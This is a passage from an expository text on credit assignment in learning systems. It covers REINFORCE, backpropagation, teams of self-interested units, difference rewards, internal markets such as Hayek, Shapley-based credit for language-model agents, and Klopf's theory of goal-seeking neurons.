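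2. The slope of *P* with respect to a weight equals *P* times the slope of log *P*. The slope of *J* is therefore the average of *r* times the slope of log *P*.
3. *P* is a product with one factor for each unit, so log *P* is a sum with one term for each unit. Only one of these terms contains the weight in question, and it belongs to the unit that has the weight.
4. That term is log *p* if the unit fires and log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. As *s* rises, these change at the rates 1 − *p* and −*p*, which both equal *a* − *p*. Since *s* changes by *x* for each unit of change in *w*, the slope with respect to *w* is (*a* − *p*)*x*.

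The slope of the expected reward is therefore the average of *r*(*a* − *p*)*x*, which is the average update divided by the step size. The gradient is the full list of these slopes, one for each weight, so on average the updates move the team's weights up the gradient of expected reward. The argument still holds when some units feed into others, because each unit's factor depends on the inputs it received. No unit needs information about what the others did or how its own action affected the result.

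This is easy to check with a team of two units. Each has one input fixed at 1 and fires with probability 0.5, and the team earns a reward of 1 only if both fire. The table gives the update to the first unit's weight, with *α* set to 1. The last column shows the update if the units first subtract the average reward, 0.25, from the reward they receive.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reward | Update | Update after subtracting 0.25 |
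|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Fires | Silent | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Silent | Fires | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Silent | Silent | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average update is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. Computing the gradient directly gives the same value. The expected reward is *p*₁*p*₂, and its slope with respect to the first unit's weight is *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂ = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

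Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, leaves the average update unchanged because *a* − *p* averages zero. But it makes the updates vary less, here reducing their standard deviation from about 0.22 to 0.18.

The same formula shows how a team's learning can stall. If both units fire only 1 percent of the time, the slope falls to about 0.0001, more than a thousand times smaller. The units almost never fire together, so they almost never receive the reward for doing so.

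### The noise in a shared reward

REINFORCE's updates point in the right direction on average, but any single one may be badly wrong. A unit's reward depends on both its own action and everyone else's, and the unit can't separate the two effects. With many units, the combined effect of the others is much larger than its own.

A larger team makes the cost easy to calculate. Suppose *n* units each fire with probability 0.5 and have an input of 1. The reward is the number that fire minus *n*/2, so every unit should learn to fire. Write *b* for a unit's value of *a* − *p*, which is +0.5 if it fires and −0.5 if it doesn't. The reward is then the sum of all the *b*s, and a unit's update is its own *b* times that sum. This has two parts:

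- The unit's own *b* times itself is always 0.25. This is the useful part.
- The unit's own *b* times the sum of the others' averages zero. It has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(*n* − 1), and it is pure noise.

The signal is one-tenth the size of the noise with 101 units and one-hundredth with 10,001. A unit's weight moves the right way on about 54 percent of trials in the smaller team and about 50.4 percent in the larger one. To shrink the noise to the size of the signal, a unit would have to average over roughly 100 trials in the smaller team and 10,000 in the larger one. The baseline can't reduce the noise any further, because subtracting *n*/2 has already made the average reward zero.

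Werfel, Xie and Seung reached a similar conclusion for a different case in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks* (2005). They compared three ways of training a single layer of units whose outputs are weighted sums. The first computes the exact gradient. The second adds a little random variation to each unit's output and learns from the effect on the shared error, much as REINFORCE does. The third randomly varies every weight instead. With the best step size for each method, varying the outputs was slower than the exact gradient by a factor equal to the number of outputs, and varying the weights was slower again by a factor equal to the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, varying the outputs would be 100 times slower than the exact gradient, and varying the weights 100,000 times slower. They cautioned that these figures depend on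 the problem, and that varying the outputs can be competitive when there are few outputs.

A designer can reduce the noise by telling each unit more about its own contribution. Difference rewards do this by comparing the system's score with the score it would have got if the unit had taken some default action. Backpropagation gives each unit even more information, so individual units don't need to experiment.

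### Computing each part's correction

Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error by going backwards through the network from its output. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 2 to a hidden unit, and the hidden unit's value passes through a weight of 3 to the output unit. The hidden value is 2 and the output is 6. If the correct answer is 5, the squared error is 1. The corrections follow in order:

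1. At the output, the squared error rises at a rate of 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 as the output rises.
2. The second weight multiplies a hidden value of 2, so the error rises at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4 as this weight rises.
3. The hidden unit affects the output through a weight of 3, so the error rises at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6 as the hidden value rises.
4. The first weight multiplies an input of 1, so its rate is also 6.

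Training then lowers each weight in proportion to its rate. If the first weight is raised from 2 to 2.01, the output becomes 6.03 and the squared error becomes 1.0609, an increase of about 6 × 0.01, which agrees with the last figure.

A single backward pass gives every weight its own correction, however many there are. In the team where every unit should fire, applying the same calculation to the formula for expected reward would give each unit its useful 0.25 without noise. This is why backpropagation can train networks that would be far too slow to train with a broadcast reward. A unit trained this way only has to pass signals forward and have its weights corrected. It needs no goal, and it doesn't vary its behaviour to find out what works.

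Backpropagation requires a formula for everything between the weight and the score, and every step of the formula must have a slope. An opponent's moves or the slipping of a robot's wheel may have no such formula. Lecture slides from MIT make this point about networks that control physical systems, whose dynamics may be unknown or noisy. A designer can substitute an approximate model, but errors in the model can cause serious problems with learning. REINFORCE needs no model because it uses only the reward actually received.

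Williams showed how to combine the two methods. The designer makes only the network's final choice random, such as which move to play. Backpropagation can then compute how much a small change in each weight would change the probability of that choice, because everything inside the network has a known formula. The learning rule multiplies each of these slopes by the reward. A network with a million units thus makes one random choice per move instead of a million, which removes most of the noise that comes from having many parts. The problem of determining which of the network's many moves contributed to the reward remains.

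Much of modern reinforcement learning, including the training of language models with rewards, uses some version of this combination, in which the system learns by trial and error and its units only receive corrections. It is the most successful way to give the whole system one general reward.

### Networks of self-interested units

Some researchers continued to give the units themselves a reward to pursue. The associative search network, which Barto, Sutton and Brouwer described in 1981, was already a team of this kind, with a single layer of learning units. Barto took the idea further in *Learning by Statistical Cooperation of Self-Interested Neuron-like Computing Elements* (1985), where he connected such units in layers. His units used a rule called associative reward-penalty:

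- After a success, Δ*w* = *α* × (*a* − *p*) × *x*, which makes the unit more likely to repeat its action.
- After a failure, Δ*w* = *λ* × *α* × (1 − *a* − *p*) × *x*, which makes it more likely to do the opposite.

The number *λ* is small, so units learn less from failures than from successes. If *λ* is zero, the rule is the same as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A small response to failure, rather than none, helps keep units from settling too early on an action that seldom works.

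One of Barto's tasks was exclusive-or, in which the network must fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit that adds weighted inputs can't do this. Adding a hidden unit makes it possible, for instance if that unit fires only when both inputs are on and then holds back the output unit. Nobody specified the hidden unit's role, and the reward depended only on what the output unit did, but Barto's networks still learned the task from one broadcast signal. This showed that self-interested units can divide up a job without a designer's instructions. Exclusive-or has only four cases, however, so it couldn't show whether the method would work in large networks.

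Philip Thomas, working with Barto, later gave such networks a firmer theoretical basis and named the units coagents. For each coagent, the signals it receives are its situation and its output is its action. In *Training spiking neural networks for reinforcement learning* (2020), Aenugu summarises the main theorem, which states that improving each coagent's behaviour separately, by following its own gradient, is equivalent to improving the whole network's behaviour. In *Asynchronous Coagent Networks* (2020), Kostas, Nota and Thomas extended the theory to networks with loops and to units that act at different times. They also proved that the learning rules converge to behaviour that no small change can improve.

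Thomas's networks deal with delayed results by broadcasting a prediction error instead of the raw reward. A separate critic estimates *V*, the total reward it expects from each situation, and sends every unit the same number:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next situation) − *V*(current situation)

If the critic's estimate was 4, no reward arrives, the new situation is worth 6 and the discount is 0.9, then *δ* is 0 + 5.4 − 4 = 1.4. This is better than expected, so every unit becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. The units get this signal before the game ends, but they still share it, so it doesn't show which of them caused the improvement.

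Aenugu, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with a network of spiking agents*, tried this with units that send brief pulses, as neurons do. In one task, the network had to find its way across a 10-by-10 grid to the only square with a reward. In another, it had to balance a pole on a moving cart for 200 time steps, with a reward of 1 for each step. The pole-balancing network had 200 hidden units and two output units, and ten copies of it jointly chose each action.

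The networks learned both tasks, and two changes to the design helped with the pole. Connecting each unit to only a few units in the next layer reduced the number that could have caused a bad choice, and using more copies of the network made learning faster. Copies that disagreed with the joint choice received the prediction error with its sign reversed, so the design had already moved some way from sending every copy the same signal. Aenugu and colleagues also compared their network on the grid with one trained by backpropagation, but warned that the comparison wasn't fair because the two used different kinds of critic. They call both tasks toy problems and expect harder ones to need better ways of reducing noise.

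These experiments show that teams of self-interested units can work, though the tasks were small by modern standards. Each unit needs only local information and one broadcast number, which could be an advantage in a brain or in hardware where backward signals are impractical. On an ordinary computer, a designer who can run backpropagation has little reason to accept the extra noise.

### The goal of a team member

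Each unit in a team tries to get as much reward as it can. This goal is as general in form as the one Klopf gave his neurons, since it can be stated without specifying a task. But Klopf's neurons each seek their own excitation, which may rise or fall regardless of what happens to the animal. A team member's reward is the whole system's score, so it has the same goal as the system. If the designer changes the score from winning at Go to winning at chess, every unit's goal changes too.

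A team therefore passes the test for grounding rather trivially. Cutting all the units off from their reward would stop the system from improving, so the system does pursue its goal through the goals of its parts. But those goals add nothing to the designer's choice of reward. The coagent theorem is a mathematical version of this point, since the updates are the same whether one describes the system as many small learners or one large one.

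A team member still has a goal in a sense that a unit trained by backpropagation does not. If someone reverses a team member's output, it will learn the opposite habit, because it learns from the results of its own actions. A unit trained by backpropagation is more like the thermostat wired to a cooler, because its corrections will still be based on the old wiring and will change it in the wrong direction until someone updates the calculation.

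Sharing one reward also removes conflicts of interest between units during training, because no unit can raise its own reward at the system's expense. It doesn't guarantee that the finished system will pursue that reward in new situations. Another drawback is that the reward gives each unit very little information about its own part in the result.

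## When parts that pursue their own rewards serve the system

Klopf's neurons can have conflicting goals, unlike the members of a team. One neuron may gain excitation while another loses it, and it isn't obvious that their separate gains will together benefit the whole brain.

Klopf thought this depended on how the system is organised. He expected heterostats to join into larger heterostats, as neurons form brains and people form cities and nations. In 1972 he described two ways this could happen. In an *integrated heterostat*, the whole gets as much as possible of what it seeks whenever every part does. In a *limited heterostat*, the system maximises the variable of one controlling part, and the other parts pursue their own within the constraints it imposes. Klopf compared an integrated society to a perfect democracy and a limited one to a dictatorship.

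Klopf believed that the brain is a limited heterostat. In his theory, the reticular formation, a network of neurons in the core of the brain, controls the rest of the brain and seeks excitation only for its own neurons. So even he didn't expect the goals of all the neurons to combine into a goal for the whole brain without central control.

His definition of an integrated heterostat assumes that every part can reach its maximum at the same time. When parts compete for something scarce, one part's maximum may rule out another's. Barto and Sutton used game theory to describe what happens in that case.

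### Equilibrium and cooperation

A set of actions is an equilibrium if no component can gain by changing its own action alone. Barto and Sutton give the example of aggressive driving in large cities. Traffic might flow better if nearly everyone drove courteously, but a driver who is courteous among aggressive ones takes serious risks, so each keeps driving aggressively.

A set of actions is *Pareto-optimal* if no component can do better except at another's expense. Courteous driving might be Pareto-optimal and better for everyone than the equilibrium in which everyone drives aggressively, but it is unstable because a few aggressive drivers among many cautious ones can get through traffic very quickly.

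A game between two units illustrates the problem. Each unit either cooperates or defects, and each cell lists unit 1's payoff first, then unit 2's.

| | Unit 2 cooperates | Unit 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Unit 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If unit 2 cooperates, unit 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If unit 2 defects, unit 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Unit 1 does better by defecting either way, and so does unit 2, so both defect. Their payoffs then total 2, whereas they would total 6 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium and the only outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal.

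However, the total payoff is the system's goal only if the designer chooses it. The designer might instead care about the worse-off unit or about something that neither unit's payoff measures.

The Soviet mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin studied learning automata, which choose actions and respond only to their own payoffs. Barto and Sutton concluded from this research that, without communication, such learners will converge to an equilibrium and can't converge to anything better. (In some other games, simple learners can keep cycling without settling.) Barto and Sutton knew of no attempt to build learners that could find these better solutions, and they thought doing so would require communication.

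### Coalitions of units

Barto and Sutton developed learning units of their own from Klopf's idea. These units respond to other signals as well as to reward, and those signals could include the activity of other units. If several connected units happen to fire together and the environment responds with something highly rewarding to each of them, their learning rule strengthens the excitatory connections among them. Activity in a few of the units then tends to set off the rest.

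The result resembles a cell assembly, the group of mutually exciting neurons that the psychologist Donald Hebb described in 1949. Hebb's rule strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, whatever the consequences. In Barto and Sutton's version, the connections strengthen because firing together has brought each unit reward. They therefore proposed that a cell assembly is literally a coalition in the game-theoretic sense. Following Klopf, they added that units might also influence one another through signals that act as rewards and penalties.

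This was a conjecture, since the units in their own associative search network weren't connected to one another.

Communication of this kind can help units find a good joint action that none of them has a reason to abandon, but it doesn't solve the game in the table. A unit that can sense its partner's choice still does better by defecting in either case, so if it learns the best action for each situation, it will learn to defect in both. Cooperation will last only if a unit's payoff depends on how the other unit responds to its actions.

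Repeated play can do this. Suppose unit 2 cooperates until unit 1 defects, and defects for ever afterwards. With a discount of *γ*, unit 1 can expect these totals:

- If it always cooperates, it gets 3 + 3*γ* + 3*γ*² + …, which is 3 / (1 − *γ*).
- If it defects from the start, it gets 5 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, which is 5 + *γ* / (1 − *γ*).

The two are equal when *γ* is 0.5, and cooperation brings more reward when *γ* is higher. But constant defection by both units is still an equilibrium, and learners may settle on it.

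An agreement to share payoffs works more directly. If the two units must split their total equally, a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 5. Each unit then earns more by cooperating, whether its partner cooperates (3 rather than 2.5) or defects (2.5 rather than 1). *Shapley-Coop* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents built on large language models. Each agent seeks its own reward, and the agents negotiate how to redistribute their earnings according to what each contributed.

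Barto and Sutton were right that components which communicate can do better than an equilibrium. But these agents negotiate in language and can transfer rewards, which neuron-like units can't do, so their success gives little support to the idea that simple units would form such coalitions just by sensing one another's activity. Negotiation may also let AI agents coordinate in ways their designers don't want.

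### Rewards that agree with the system's score

A designer who controls the rewards doesn't have to wait for the units to reach an agreement. The difference reward gives each unit the system's score minus the score with that unit's action replaced by a default. In the two-unit game, let the score be the total payoff and let the default be defection. Unit 1's rewards are then:

- If both cooperate, the score is 6. It would have been 5 if unit 1 had defected, so unit 1 receives 1.
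- If only unit 1 cooperates, the score is 5. It would have been 2, so unit 1 receives 3.
- If unit 1 defects, its action is already the default, so it receives 0.

Each unit receives 1 or 3 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so both cooperate. The choice of default doesn't affect this. With cooperation as the default, unit 1 would receive 0 for cooperating and −1 or −3 for defecting, so the difference in reward between its two actions would be the same.

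A shared reward would also make both units cooperate here, but the difference reward is much less noisy in a large system. For example, in the team whose units should all learn to fire, a unit's difference reward, with silence as the default, is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't, no matter what thousands of other units do.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, give two conditions for a good private reward. The system should be *factored*, meaning that a change in one component's behaviour raises that component's reward if and only if it raises the system's score. The reward should also have high *learnability*, meaning that it depends mainly on the component's own behaviour and only weakly on that of other components.

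A shared reward is perfectly factored but has poor learnability in a large system, while a reward that depended only on the component's own action would have perfect learnability but usually wouldn't be factored. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that in general no set of rewards can be perfect in both respects. The difference reward is a good compromise because subtracting the score for the default action cancels much of the other components' effect on the reward. The subtraction can't change which of the component's actions is best, since the score for the default action doesn't depend on what the component did.

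Wolpert and colleagues tested three rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which is about a bar that is enjoyable only when it is neither empty nor crowded. Each week, 168 simulated agents each choose one of seven nights to attend. A night with *x* visitors adds

*x* × e^(−*x*/6)

to the system's score. This is highest with six visitors, when it is about 2.2. There are far too many agents for every night to have six, so the best arrangement puts six on each of six nights and crowds the other 132 into the seventh. The agents learn from experience which nights have paid well. These were typical scores after 2,000 weeks:

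| Reward to each agent | System's score |
|---|---|
| Difference reward, with staying away as the default | 13.05 |
| The whole system's score | 6.01 |
| An equal share of the score for the night attended | 3.25 |

The equal shares failed even though they add up exactly to the system's score. An agent in the crowd of 132 receives almost nothing, while the seventh visitor on a six-person night would receive about 0.31. Agents therefore leave the crowd until all seven nights have about 24 visitors and each night is worth only about 0.44. Under the difference reward, a seventh visitor would receive about −0.03, because the night is slightly worse with seven than with six. Agents stay in the crowd because their reward there is practically zero, which is better than −0.03.

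The shared reward eventually led to the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. When only one night counted towards the score, it took five times as long.

Similar conflicts arise when computers route data. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) explains them with an example of six drivers and two routes between the same towns. Each route has a narrow road, which delays each driver by 10 units for every driver on it, and a wide road, which delays each driver by 50 units plus 1 for every driver on it. With three drivers on each route, each driver's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83 units.

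Now suppose someone builds a short link that lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The link costs 10 plus 1 for every driver on it. The first driver to take it lowers their own cost by 2, to 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, but raises the cost for the three drivers on the second narrow road to 93. The total for all six rises by 26. Other drivers follow for the same reason, until two are using each of the three possible routes and every driver's cost is 92, up from 83 before the link was built.

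Wolpert and Tumer compared two kinds of simulated network. In one, each router chose the lowest-cost path for its own traffic. In the other, routers learned from rewards designed to agree with the cost to the whole network. Costs were up to 32 percent higher in the first kind, even though its routers had exact cost information and the learning routers had to estimate costs.

Factored rewards remove conflicts of interest, but they don't guarantee the best result. If a pair of units scores 1 only when both fire, both staying silent is still an equilibrium, because neither unit can improve the score alone. The designer also needs a score and a way to estimate what it would have been under the default. In all these systems, the designer chooses the system's goal and then derives the components' goals from it.

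### Markets inside a program

In a market, components pay one another for useful work, and money enters the system only when the environment pays for a result, so the system doesn't have to calculate centrally what each component contributed.

John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, used this idea to train collections of if-then rules. In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985), each rule has a number called its strength, which serves as its money. Rules bid for the right to act when their conditions are met, and each bid is proportional to the rule's strength and to how specific its conditions are. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules that helped meet its conditions, and it collects the bid of any later winner whose conditions it helps meet. Holland compares each rule to a middleman and the environment to the ultimate consumer.

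Suppose that rules act one after another in a fixed chain, each rule bids a tenth of its strength, and the last rule receives a reward of 10 each time. The last rule's strength settles at 100, where its bid equals its reward. The rule before it receives that bid of 10 each time, so its strength also settles at 100, and so on back to the start of the chain. A rule that sends the right message without bringing about the right situation tends to lose strength, because it gives up its bid and often gets nothing back.

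Each rule passes reward only to the rules that acted just before it, so reward moves back one step each time the chain runs. A rule 20 steps from the end therefore starts to benefit only after about 20 runs. Holland suggested shortening this delay with general rules that stay active throughout a plan, such as a rule for going home.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000) write in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that rule systems of this kind never built long chains that solved interesting problems. They blame unclear ownership. When the environment gives a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it, so a rule can profit just by being active at the right time, even if it makes the system perform worse.

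Their own system, Hayek, is a population of small programs that compete in auctions. The highest bidder buys control of the whole world, pays the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward along with the price that the next owner pays. Successful programs create mutated copies of themselves and receive part of the copies' profits, while the system removes programs that lose their starting capital. Three principles hold the economy together:

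- Some program owns everything that can earn a reward.
- All transactions are voluntary. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.
- What one program pays, another receives, apart from a tiny tax on computing time.

If the programs make only profitable deals, a new program can earn money only by increasing the total that the world pays to the system.

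Hayek's main test was to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks. Hayek started with random programs and small problems, and learned to solve almost all problems with stacks 200 blocks high. The other methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried could handle stacks of at most eight blocks, on an easier version of the task and with a hand-coded count of the blocks already in place. Hayek also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and solved 15 commercial sliding puzzles.

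These results depended on the rules of the market. When programs were allowed to create money, they did so without solving the hard problems. When too much money leaked out, the economy collapsed into nearly random behaviour. When Baum and Durdanovic chose winners at random, giving higher bids better odds, the system never solved a problem with more than six blocks. An earlier version, described in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999), solved large block problems when it received rewards for partial progress.

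Hayek comes close to what Klopf's sponsors wanted. Its programs have one general goal, to make a profit, and together they perform specialised tasks. But they stack blocks only because the designers pay for stacked blocks.

A market may work in practice without a proof that it should. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) supplied a proof for a market in which each component can perform one kind of action. The market uses a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a component does best by bidding exactly what winning is worth to it. If winning is worth 6 to a component and its best rival bids 4, it pays 4 whether it bids 5 or 6. If it bid 3, it would lose the auction and miss a profit of 2. If the rival bids 7, outbidding it would mean paying 7 for something worth 6.

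The value of winning is the immediate reward plus the discounted winning bid at the next step. Chang and colleagues proved that it is an equilibrium for every component to bid the true long-term value of its action to the system. When they all do so, the component with the best action wins every auction.

The Vickrey auction introduces a new problem if the seller receives the winning bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, because a buyer can then bid far too much without paying more. Sellers respond to these inflated prices, as in a market bubble. The remedy was to include at least two copies of each component, so that the two highest bids are the same in equilibrium.

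The copies also provide competition, which discourages bad equilibria. In one such equilibrium, winning is worth 1 to one component and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. Neither can gain by changing its bid alone, because the first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2. The worse component therefore keeps control.

In one simulation, components had to move along a row of positions to reach a reward of 0.8 at the far end. No market found the best route without copies of its components. With copies, two payment schemes avoided a market bubble. The remaining scheme still let the amounts paid and received differ, and in it, components that moved away from the goal outbid those that moved towards it.

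In another test, the components rotated or shifted distorted images of handwritten digits so that a separate, already trained program could recognise them. They received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and averaged 0.933. On a navigation task, a market choosing among trained skills adapted faster to a new target than a single central learner with the same skills did.

These results are encouraging, but the problems were small. The designers supplied the useful actions in advance, and the proof shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't show that learners will reach it. Chang and colleagues describe the currency as "grounded in the reward", and the designer sets that reward.

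### Units that seek influence

Stephen Chung's *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) applies a similar approach to neuron-like units, but without auctions. Only the output unit receives the task's reward. Each hidden unit receives a reward when its outgoing weights grow. The output unit learns to give useful signals large weights, while the weights on random noise shrink towards zero, so the size of a hidden unit's outgoing weights roughly measures how much it contributes.

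For a hidden unit with one outgoing weight *v*, the reward is

*v* × Δ*v*

where Δ*v* is the latest change in the weight. If the weight goes from 2 to 2.1, the unit receives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. A change from −2 to −2.1 earns the same, because a strong inhibitory connection also has a large influence. With several outgoing weights, the unit adds up these products. It then learns by trial and error, with REINFORCE, as a team member would.

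Klopf had used the same measure of a unit's worth in 1969, when he and Earl Gose replaced hidden units that had small outgoing weights. Chung made the measure a goal for each unit to pursue, and compared this method with a shared reward and with backpropagation in networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The table gives average returns over ten runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Growth in outgoing weights | Shared reward | Backpropagation |
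|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer, a logic task | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 390 | 164 | 412 |
| Acrobot, a swinging robot arm | −97 | −134 | −92 |
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | 111 | −94 | 72 |

Chung's rule did much better than the plain shared reward and was usually close to backpropagation. An improved shared-reward method came closer on the pole, where it scored 364, but not on the multiplexer, where it scored 0.28. On the multiplexer, larger networks did better with Chung's rule, while networks with a shared reward did best at a quarter of the standard size.

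Of the designs described here, this is the closest to Klopf's. The hidden units have the same general goal on every task and never receive the task's reward. But the designer supplies the system's goal, which affects the hidden units indirectly because the output unit strengthens only the connections that help it earn reward.

The agreement between the two levels is only approximate. Chung proved that the error grows with the square of a unit's outgoing weights. A linear approximation describes the unit's effect well while those weights are small, but can fail as they grow. The units that have been most successful at their own goals are therefore the most likely to work against the system's goal. Chung's remedy is to keep shrinking all the weights slightly, which also makes hidden units compete for limited influence. On the multiplexer, a small amount of shrinking worked best. A follow-up,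 *Unbiased Weight Maximization* (2023), analyses units that either fire or stay silent, and looks for better rules by treating their outputs as if they could take any value between 0 and 1.

A designer can also invent local rewards without deriving them from the system's score. In *Giving Up Control Neurons as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Ott (2020) rewarded units for firing, for keeping the number of active units near a target, and for correctly predicting which units would fire next. Ott also penalized units that were always active or always silent. When these local rewards were added to the shared reward for balancing a pole, a five-layer network learned the task in 4,824 trials on average. With the shared reward alone, it did not learn the task within the 20,000-trial limit.

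Ott calls these results very preliminary. Each "neuron" was itself a deep neural network, and no theorem connects the local rewards to balancing a pole. The local rewards may have helped by giving units feedback on their own actions. Every successful network also received the task reward, so the system's goal came from that reward and the local rewards only assisted with it.

### Dividing credit among language-model agents

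The same problem now arises again with components far more capable than a neuron. A system may use one language-model agent to plan, another to search and a third to write code, then receive a single score for the final answer.

Under Minsky's local scheme, the coder would earn a reward for doing what the planner asked, and under his global scheme it would earn one only if the final answer was right. In *Local Responsibility*, Minsky recommends the global scheme when mistakes are very dangerous or there is plenty of time. The global scheme might teach Charles, the salesman, to check the inventory himself. The local scheme lets many agents improve at once, each at its own job.

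He adds that credit should also depend on the subproblem. Pushing a block aside to make room for another may help when building a tower, but a builder who concluded that pushing blocks is generally useful would never finish another tower.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces a training method, SHARP, that gives every agent three rewards: a shared reward for the accuracy of the answer, an individual reward for its contribution, and a reward related to its use of tools. SHARP calculates the individual contribution with a version of the *Shapley value* from game theory. The Shapley value is the amount an agent adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join.

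Suppose a planner working alone would solve 30 percent of problems, a coder alone would solve 10 percent, and the two together would solve 80 percent. The planner adds 30 points if it joins first and 70 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 50. The coder adds 10 or 50, so its value is 30. The two values add up to the team's 80. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes turning such shares into training signals for language-model agents.

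Shapley values don't necessarily create good incentives, even though they are often called fair. Suppose the planner changes its methods so that it solves 60 percent alone, but the pair solves only 70 percent. The planner adds 60 points whether it joins first or second, so its Shapley value rises from 50 to 60 as the team gets worse. As in the bar problem, shares that add up to the system's score can still reward a component for lowering that score. SHARP's shared reward for accuracy should partly counteract this.

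Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation when there are many agents, because the designer needs a score for every possible group. Ten agents can form 1,023 groups. SHARP therefore samples some of the groups, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models.

The survey describes another difficulty with training methods that compare each attempt with an average. An average shared by all the agents may suit none of them. Suppose a planner usually scores 0.9 and a coder 0.1, and the method compares both with 0.5. A poor plan that scores 0.7 will look like a success, while an unusually good piece of code that scores 0.3 will look like a failure. SHARP avoids this by making the comparison separately for each agent.

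Some methods use another language model to assign credit to the agents. In LLM-MCA, which *From Reasoning to Agentic* also covers, a model reads the whole exchange between the agents and assesses what each contributed. The designer still chooses the task, but the model's assessments, including any mistaken ones, determine what each agent learns to do. QLLM instead has a language model write a short program that calculates the credit. A person can read and test that program before training begins, which is much harder to do with thousands of separate assessments.

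## Whether neurons pursue goals of their own

Klopf based his design on the claim that neurons act to increase their own excitation and that animal intelligence results. If this is true, engineers have a working example to copy. His argument combines three claims that need separate evidence: a neuron's learning can be described as maximising something, neurons maximise their own excitation, and engineers should build machines the same way.

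### What a single cell can do

A cell doesn't need a nervous system to have a goal in the minimal sense. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by tumbles, which point it in a random new direction. It senses whether the concentration of nutrients has risen over the last few seconds and tumbles less often if it has, so it drifts towards food even though it can't steer.

Barto and Sutton report that Klopf stressed that neurons are living organisms too, with a long evolution behind them. Barto and Sutton thought a neuron's processing power might be closer to a microprocessor's than to a logic gate's, though they didn't intend the comparison to be precise. Their later textbook gives *E. coli* as an example of a single cell that seeks some stimuli and avoids others.

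The comparison with *E. coli* makes Klopf's idea more plausible, but only up to a point. *E. coli* inherits its rule for tumbling, whereas Klopf's neuron has to learn which inputs to respond to. A bacterium that finds food also leaves more offspring, but a neuron's genes reach the next generation only if the animal reproduces. Evolution should therefore favour neurons that help the animal, whether or not they get much excitation. The comparison suggests that a cell has enough machinery to pursue a goal, but it doesn't show which goal a neuron would have.

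### Electric currents and epilepsy

Under Klopf's rule, a neuron that receives more excitation shortly after firing strengthens the excitatory synapses that led it to fire. If inhibition follows instead, the neuron strengthens the inhibitory synapses that were active. *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (Klopf, 1972) points out that this suggests a simple test. An experimenter can apply a weak current that excites or inhibits a neuron for a while, then measure how often the neuron fires once the current is off.

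In 1953 Rusinov used an electric current to excite the motor cortex of rabbits. While the current was on, lights and sounds that had previously had no effect made a limb move. They continued to do so for up to 30 minutes after the current stopped, but only if the rabbit had responded to them while it was on.

Bindman, Lippold and Redfearn worked on a much smaller scale in 1964, using a current that affected at most about five neurons in a rat's cortex. The current alone was too weak to make a neuron fire. After five to ten minutes of exciting current, the neurons fired faster for up to five hours. An inhibiting current had the opposite effect, as Klopf's rule predicts.

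A larger set of experiments fitted Klopf's theory less well. Bureš and Burešová reviewed tests on nearly 250 neurons in rats, in which a sound or touch came just before a current. Of the neurons that changed their behaviour, about half changed as Klopf expected and half did the reverse. Klopf suggested that the artificial current might have caused the discrepancy, since he knew of no such reversals when researchers stimulated the brain's own pathways. He acknowledged that if the reversals were real, his theory would need a second type of neuron, one that seeks inhibition.

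Klopf also used evidence from epilepsy. When researchers freeze a small patch of a rabbit's cortex, the damaged area produces abnormal bursts of activity. A second abnormal area, called a mirror focus, then appears at the matching point on the other side of the brain. At first it is active only when the original area is, but after about a week it continues by itself, even if a surgeon removes the original. Klopf proposed that the week of excitation from the damaged tissue had acted as a reward and strengthened excitatory synapses on the other side.

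He had assumed that an input can't reinforce itself, because otherwise repetition alone would strengthen any habit. His theory therefore also predicted that the mirror focus would need a second source of input. When researchers cut the mirror focus's connections to deeper parts of the brain, it never became independent.

Goddard's 1967 experiments showed that mild stimulation could also lead to epilepsy. He stimulated rats' brains for one minute a day. Convulsions began after 15 days of stimulation in the amygdala and 74 days in the caudate-putamen, but 200 days in the reticular formation produced none. Klopf concluded that epilepsy spreads because overactive tissue keeps rewarding or punishing the neurons it reaches.

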